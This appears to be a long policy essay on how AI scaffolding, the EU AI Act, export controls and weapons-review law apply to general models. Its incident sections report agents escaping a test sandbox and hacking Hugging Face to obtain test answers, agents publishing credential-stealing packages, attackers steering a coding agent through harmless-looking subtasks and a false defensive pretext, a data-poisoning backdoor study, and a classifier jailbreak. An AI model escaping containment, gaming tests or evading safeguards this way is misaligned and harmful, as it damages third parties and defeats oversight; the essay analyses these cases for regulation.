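Without tools, models had done badly on a set of tests that involved finding and exploiting memory errors in short programs. In June 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gave models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python, and allowed repeated attempts. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group.

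Most later studies compare one kind of scaffolding with another, because a model with no tools cannot attempt many of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected several such comparisons, and *SpatialBench* (2025) adds one on spatial biology, the study of which genes are active in which parts of a tissue.

| Model | Task | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Changes to real software projects (SWE-bench Pro) | 45.9%, standard test scaffold | 55.4%, Claude Code |
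| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified Mini) | 34%, general-purpose scaffold | 68%, scaffold made for software repair |
| GPT-5.4 | Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2) | 69.7%, original scaffold | 77.0%, after automated improvements |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Analysis of spatial biology data | 38.4%, basic coding scaffold | 61.7%, scaffold made for biology data |

On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all used the standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher when run in Claude Code, the coding agent made by its developer, Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, scaffolding often matters more than the choice of model. They add that an experiment varying both could prove them wrong.

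*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with the same three coding scaffolds. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved almost the same share of tasks with every scaffold, while Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. Across 642 tasks, the choice of model explained 2.7 per cent of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent. The scaffold had more effect on token use, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

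These findings are compatible if the size of the effect depends on how different the scaffolds are. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three scaffolds built for coding, while some of the largest gaps in the table come from using a general scaffold for specialised work. The kind of task also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. It estimated 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific results and 0.15 for one on web browsing, although the second figure is very uncertain.

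There is some evidence that stronger models need less scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gathered software-repair results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33.6 to 53.6 per cent of tasks, depending on its scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 20 points to about 4. The comparison is rough because it treats the two later models as one and covers fewer scaffolds for them. Scores also tend to bunch together as a test gets easier.

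On biology data, Opus 4.5 still gained 23 points from a better scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study of ten models by Hu and colleagues that found the same split between tasks. As models improved, the benefit of a richer scaffold shrank for fixing reported bugs but grew for open-ended programming. Models may therefore stop needing scaffolding on familiar tasks first.

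Scaffolding can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about conduct rules for banks. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1 per cent when the model had to search for the bank's policy. The other models varied less, but the evidence that the effect differs between models was only suggestive.

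A test result therefore describes a model together with the scaffold the testers used. A model that seems harmless in the developer's tests may be more capable a year later, when somebody has written a better scaffold for it. Counting tools would not help regulators, because more tools are not always better. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent after engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

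### Model and system in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for models and systems and has no separate category for AI agents. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the law, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system, so both sets of rules can apply.

Duties for general models depend mainly on generality and training compute, while duties for systems depend on purpose. A system is "high-risk" if it is meant for certain uses in eight listed areas, such as employment and law enforcement, or is a safety part of certain regulated products, such as machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and have the system assessed before selling it.

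Under the Act, the purpose that counts is the "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider intends. The test therefore depends first on the maker's purpose, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's test depends on the purpose of whoever holds the chemical. The evidence is mostly what the provider has written, including instructions, advertising and terms of use.

Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and this expressly includes changes to general-purpose systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). Anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or puts their own name on it, also becomes its provider.

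The original provider stops being responsible for that system but must cooperate with the new provider, for example by supplying documentation and describing known failures. It has no such duty if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave a hospital or a recruiter to meet the requirements without the company's documents.

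Adding tools does not by itself make a system high-risk. A firm could give a chatbot a browser, a code runner and access to the firm's files without changing its purpose to one in the listed areas. Another firm could trigger Article 25 without adding any tools, just by using the chatbot to rank job applicants.

A general system has no single intended purpose, so lawyers disagree about how to apply this. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance says that providers could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and not preventing that use. Regulators might answer that a provider whose terms allow the use has accepted it as a purpose. The article also discusses whether one employee who screens CVs with a tool whose terms forbid it could turn the whole company into a provider.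 Barry Scannell of William Fry, another law firm, calls the provisions a "massive time bomb".

Savova's distinction fits the wording better, since "intended" means more than "possible". But it benefits providers who write narrow terms and do little to enforce them.

Tools matter more directly in the rules for models. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the model's size, training data and the compute used. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the Commission may also consider the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

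That last criterion is awkward in a rule about models, because the same weights can have no tools in one product and fifty in another. The Commission could look at the tools the developer supplies, or at those the model can use well. The second reading matches the risk better, particularly for open-weight models, whose users choose the tools themselves.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, sets out how. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires companies that sign to use up-to-date methods for bringing out what a model can do. These methods must match both what likely misusers can do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The appendix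 gives scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning as examples of what testers should adapt.

A developer that expects customers to run its model as a coding agent should therefore test it as one. Of the Act's provisions, this one best addresses the measurements above, although a test can include only the scaffolds that exist at the time.

Some of these rules already apply, but in July 2026 the EU postponed others through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review and the law firm VdA list the new dates for high-risk systems.

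| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties of general model providers, including systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty of chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
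| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 has little practical effect yet, because the high-risk duties it would transfer do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### An export control on the carrier

Export law has dealt with hacking software since 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, added an entry on "intrusion software". The group did this in response to findings by reporters and researchers that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

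The arrangement defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, alter how a program runs so that the program carries out outside instructions, or do both. Spyware hidden on a victim's phone is an example.

The entry controls systems, equipment and software "specially designed or modified" for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering this software, but not the software itself. An exporter of commercial spyware would need a licence for the program that builds a customised infection and for the server that directs infected phones, but not for the infection. In the terms of weapons law, the entry controls the carrier but not the payload, which is the reverse of the popular idea that only payloads count.

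The drafters left malicious code itself out of the controls because security researchers constantly send each other samples of it, and people unknowingly carry it across borders on infected laptops. Even so, researchers feared that the controls would cover their ordinary work, and an American draft of 2015 drew so many objections that the government withdrew it. In 2017 the Wassenaar states narrowed the wording and exempted certain exchanges for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American version took effect in March 2022, with a licence exception for much legitimate security work.

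An AI hacking agent consists of a general model and scaffolding that directs it, and the entry treats the two differently. The model is not specially designed for any of the controlled functions, even if it writes excellent attack code. Under American rules, software generally doesn't count as "specially designed" if its maker developed it as a general-purpose product. A model fine-tuned on attack code to write intrusion software is closer to being controlled, because the entry also includes the word "modified".

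The scaffolding fits much better. A program built to have a model search for flaws, write code that exploits them, send that code to a target and direct it afterwards performs all the controlled functions. But several limits narrow this conclusion:

- An ordinary coding agent isn't specially designed for attacks, and a user who only types hostile instructions into it has probably not "modified" the software.
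- An agent that logs in with stolen passwords may never create intrusion software at all.
- The Wassenaar lists do not cover software in the public domain, so anyone may publish a hacking scaffold for the whole world to download.
- A customer who uses an agent through a website may not receive any software, and American officials have generally not treated remote use of a program as an export of it.
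- The control has no effect on attackers who build a scaffold in their own country and use it from there.

An AI hacking agent sold to foreign customers and installed on their machines would probably need a licence, but a free one with the same abilities would not.

### One model in four set-ups

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, as in the example for the fine-tuning rules, and sells it in the EU. Four customers use the same weights.

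| Set-up | EU duties for the system | Intrusion software control |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Does not apply |
| Chat with a code runner | Same as chat only | Does not apply |
| Hacking agent sold to security firms | No high-risk duties, because hacking is not a listed use | Probably applies to the scaffold when the seller exports it |
| Hospital triage product | High-risk duties from December 2027, or possibly August 2028 | Does not apply |

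The model's developer has the same duties in all four cases, because the model was trained with enough compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk. These duties include assessing the risk that people will use the model for hacking. If training had taken only 4 × 10^24 operations, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the presumption would not apply. The code runner might then help the Commission justify designating the model as one with systemic risk.

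The code runner probably adds the most ability, since it lets the model test and correct its work, but it changes the legal position least. The system is a general assistant with or without it, and neither the EU's list of uses nor the export entry covers general assistants. The law also doesn't count every copy of the model as having the most dangerous tools attached, unlike type-counting, which treated missile silos that way.

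Criminal law fills part of the gap for the hacking agent. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems makes it an offence to sell a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such attacks, if the seller intends buyers to commit them. A firm that sells the same agent to genuine security testers has no such intention, so its sales can be lawful.

The triage product is regulated most strictly, although it may have no tools beyond a form for entering symptoms. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use because a bad ranking can delay treatment for someone who needs it urgently. If the product also counts as a medical device, the later date may apply. A supplier that builds it directly on the model is the provider of a new system. A hospital that starts using a general chatbot for triage would become the provider under Article 25.

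These results make sense if the AI Act's rules on systems are mainly about mistakes in decisions that affect people. But they are a poor guide to which set-up an attacker would want, and the rules on models have to deal with that.

### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

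The attackers used their own scaffolding to connect Claude Code to common security-testing tools. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. They did not need to steal or retrain the weights. The model made mistakes, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

Anthropic investigated its own product and published few technical details, so outsiders could not check the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The account is still useful for classification. Claude Code remained a general programming tool throughout the attacks, while the attackers' scaffolding was designed for intrusion. The scaffolding may well fit the Wassenaar wording, but the attackers had no need to export it. Anthropic was in a better position to act than any licensing officer, because the model ran on its servers and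 it could see the requests and close the accounts. Nobody else could have seen the requests if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test. On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents responsible were built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not released, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

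OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

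Configuration tests normally rest on the assumption that a person decides how a thing is set up. OpenAI had chosen a set-up without internet access, but its agents obtained that access themselves. An inspector who had approved the sandbox before then would have approved a different configuration from the one in place during the attack.

The case started a dispute about whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act defines that term only for AI systems, not for models. The definition covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

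OpenAI told the AI Office, but the definition may not have required it to. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. Bastians and Herbosch think this wider reading is right because the reports are meant to tell regulators about large risks, and a model that attacks others is clearly one.

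Their argument about the rule's purpose is persuasive, but a company facing a fine could reply that the Act's definition is closed and guidelines cannot extend it. OpenAI's conduct suggests that companies will use this uncertainty. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which cites a Commission spokesperson. It did file a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

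American state laws were no clearer. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to establish here.

The other European dispute concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads it as exempting tests like OpenAI's, and notes that the reporting duty also depends on market access. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents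 compromised Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the unreleased model's part.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception fits an escape poorly, because it refers to trials deliberately run outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents inside one. But reading the exemption broadly also has an odd result. The Act requires developers to test their strongest models adversarially, and the Code expects them to bring out the models' full abilities. If the exemption covered everything that happened during such a test, the Act would require developers to do something dangerous and then stop applying when it went wrong.

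The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied: "That is not enough for legal certainty." Under the Commission's suggestion, a model could be on the market before anyone outside the company had used it, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". Amending the Act would be a cleaner solution but take longer.

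In October 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026). Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

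*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. Before it could fine OpenAI or Anthropic over a model the company never released, the Commission would have to establish that the Act applied to that model during the test.

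## General models inside weapon systems

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used solely for military purposes. An army that builds a general model into a weapon is subject to other rules, including Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually do this review, asking, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target.

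More than 170 states have accepted this duty. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974. No international body checks the reviews, and most governments keep them secret.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews extends them to weapons bought off the shelf and to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Installing a commercial target-finding model in an old missile would therefore call for a new review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice needs one.

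### Whether advice is a means of warfare

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, mistakes in the software could kill the wrong people even if every bomb had passed its legal review and hit where the crew aimed it.

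Government definitions of "weapon" differ on whether a program that produces a ranked list of names would count as one. Australia's 2005 instruction on weapons reviews lists "targeting devices" among weapons, which could include such a program. A US Defense Department working group limited weapon systems to components with a "direct injury or damaging effect" on people or property, which a ranked list of names does not have.

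The ICRC's commentary on the protocol interprets "methods and means" broadly, to include weapons in the widest sense and the way armies use them. Justin McClelland, a British army lawyer, argued in 2003 that equipment becomes part of a means of warfare if it analyses data before passing it to the attacking force, because the analysis is then integral to the targeting decision. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has since made a similar case for reviewing decision-support software that is integral to military decisions.

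The main objection to the broad reading is that it has no obvious limit. Weather forecasts, maps and spreadsheets all influence who gets attacked, and no ministry could review them all. McClelland's distinction partly answers this, because a map does not pick anybody out. A second objection is that the officer who orders the strike has a separate duty, under Article 57 of the protocol, to do everything feasible to verify the target. This objection is weaker when the officer has 20 seconds and cannot see why the software chose the name.

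Reviewing the use of these models as a "method" of warfare may work better than reviewing the models as "weapons". An army that starts choosing targets from machine-ranked lists has adopted a new way of fighting. Its lawyers could review that practice, including the software's error rate and the time officers get to check each target, without classifying a language model as a weapon.

### A weapon and its components

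For 13 years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps. Their group of experts has worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revises after each round. In the 2025 versions, an autonomous weapon is an integrated combination of "one or more weapons and technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those steps.

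Under this definition, neither the explosive nor the model is an autonomous weapon by itself. Someone has to connect them so that the model's choice leads to an attack. An army could turn a system into an autonomous weapon by removing its approval button, without changing the model or the explosive. Similarly, soldiers can change a Claymore mine's legal status by attaching a tripwire.

The definition also covers older machines that follow fixed rules, such as ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that rules written for such machines do not fit modern AI, whose decisions are hard to interpret. It proposes a separate definition for AI-enabled weapons, based on how the models behave. This would focus attention on the riskiest component, but a treaty would then have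 to distinguish modern AI from ordinary software, and engineers keep changing where that line falls.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future agreement. On 21 November they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The definition could change during those two years.

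### The Pentagon's directive

The United States already has rules for its own forces in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the department can rewrite. The directive treats a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes.

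The directive allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each target, but designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that the system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt from these approvals, including supervised ones that defend staffed bases against missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, a provision that the Harvard clinic and Human Rights Watch criticised.

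A weapon that an operator normally controls still needs senior approval if it also has an autonomous mode. This rule avoids the Claymore problem, because nobody has to find out which mode a crew used on a given day. But the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, cyber tools or anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a hacking agent, no matter how freely the agent chooses its victims.

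According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Parts of the directive may therefore have changed.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose an American brigade uses the same language model for three jobs. On a headquarters computer, it summarises supply reports to show a staff officer which units are short of fuel. It also uses drone footage, intercepted messages and scouts' reports to rank 40 suspected enemy positions, from which an officer chooses what to strike. A compressed version runs on a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and dives into its target. This version compares the camera image with a description of enemy vehicles and picks a vehicle to attack. American officials would do the legal review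 under their own policy, but the table uses Article 36 because most other states are bound by it.

| Job | Article 36 review | UN draft definition | Pentagon directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising supply reports | No | Not covered, since there is no weapon | Not covered |
| Ranking targets for an officer | Disputed | Not covered while a person selects the target | Covered if the software is part of a weapon system, but without senior review |
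| Choosing targets on a loitering munition | Yes, before the state adopts it | Covered | Covered, with senior review before development and before fielding |

Nobody has to examine the supply tool as a weapon at any stage. This can become a problem because the tool can help find targets without any change to its software. For example, an analyst could paste in captured enemy supply reports and ask where the fuel lorries will stop tonight.

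Officials may disagree about whether the directive applies to the ranking tool at all. If the tool is connected to a launcher, they can treat the whole as a semi-autonomous weapon system, which needs testing and a clear interface but no senior approval. If it runs on a separate laptop and the officer phones in the coordinates, they can more easily call it office software, even though the list and the officer's reliance on it are the same. The law on attacks applies in either case, but only when somebody plans or orders a strike.

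The rules apply to the loitering munition as an assembled weapon. If an operator previously steered it, adding the model makes it autonomous, and the directive requires senior approval for that kind of modification.

It is harder to say whether replacing the model later requires a new senior review. The directive requires one when a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Developers release new models every few months, and in one sense each replacement changes the algorithm entirely. But a new model may behave almost the same as the old one, and a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. A sensible reviewer would retest the munition after either change and use the results to decide whether it needs a new review.

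None of these rules regulates the model itself. The directive comes closest, because it requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses", but its drafters meant the capability inside the weapon. A department can also define the use of a munition much more easily than the use of a general model. The model's developer has the same duties under European and Californian law whether or not it has an army as a customer.

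### Two limits in Anthropic's contract

The law mainly regulates how a general model is used, so a supplier may try to restrict that use by contract. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists them as mostly undisputed.

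The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Its terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

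In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

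The department held that the law, and officials answerable to the president, should set the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which he described as giving it an approval role in operations. He also warned that a hostile supplier might disable or alter a model during a war.

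The Pentagon's directive allows a model to choose targets once senior officials approve, so using one in the loitering munition could fall within "all lawful uses", but Anthropic's terms forbade it. The ranking tool seems to have been acceptable to both sides, because an officer makes the choice. The Pentagon has the better case that a commander should not have to telephone a company during a battle. Anthropic's point about reliability matches a requirement the department already imposes on itself, so much of the disagreement was about who should judge whether a model meets it. A contract gives that judgement to the company, which knows the model's failures best but does not see how soldiers use it, while a policy leaves it with the department, which can later relax the policy.

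On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then issued two designations under different statutes, according to Anthropic's court brief (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

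On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the designation before her was unlawful. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to choose a different supplier. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

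On 25 September a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November.

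Neither case was about where to set the limit on autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic won both completely, the Pentagon could still buy a model without those restrictions.

### Keeping commercial models out of weapons

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaif, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute argue that armies should insulate their systems from commercial foundation models. Companies train these models on vast amounts of public text that nobody has fully checked, including personal data, so an adversary could plant harmful material in it. Military engineers cannot trace such a model's origins as they can the parts of a missile.

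The worry about planted material has experimental support. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could install a hidden trigger in language models of up to 13 billion weights, and that larger models did not need more. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show whether so few documents could teach something subtler, such as ignoring a certain kind of vehicle.

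One argument for using general models in weapon systems is that armies would lose too much without them, because no defence ministry has enough text of its own to train a comparable model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each Claude model before approving it, and the model doesn't change after delivery. But testers cannot try every input, and they are unlikely to try a trigger that an enemy has chosen well.

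Separation is also hard to enforce once developers publish a model's weights. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some at institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army, described a military intelligence tool based on Meta's Llama model, whose terms then prohibited military use. A supplier can refuse customers if it keeps its weights private, but a government that requires separation can impose it only on its own forces.

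The case for separation is strongest for the loitering munition. It only needs to recognise a few kinds of vehicle, and a small image model can learn to do that from pictures the army has collected and checked itself. The supply tool needs general language ability, but a planted error would more often delay a fuel delivery than kill someone. The ranking tool is the difficult one because it has to read messages and reports of every kind and its mistakes can be fatal.

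## One model with two sets of safeguards and the US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over how soldiers could use Claude, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could access the company's two newest products, one of which was already on sale to the public. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Both products ran on the same model and differed only in their safeguards.

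### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. The group belongs to Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic started in April because its first model of this strength was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the two products are the same underlying model.

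The main difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange with Fable 5 as it happens. If they detect a request about hacking or most kinds of biology or chemistry, or suspect an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and planned a third version for selected biologists, with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

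These are three configurations of one platform. The classifiers are separate programs, so Anthropic can switch them on or off without retraining the model. A customer who wants to get past them has to trick them, which security researchers call jailbreaking.

Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

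### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. On 12 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other senior officials held a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A White House official later described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

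Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. He wrote that the company needed a licence, until further notice, to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, which included foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

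The shutdown worried allied governments. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had cut off British researchers, companies and hospitals that were studying or testing the model.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

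### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the president on technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

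Anthropic replied on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tried to reproduce the results with weaker models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

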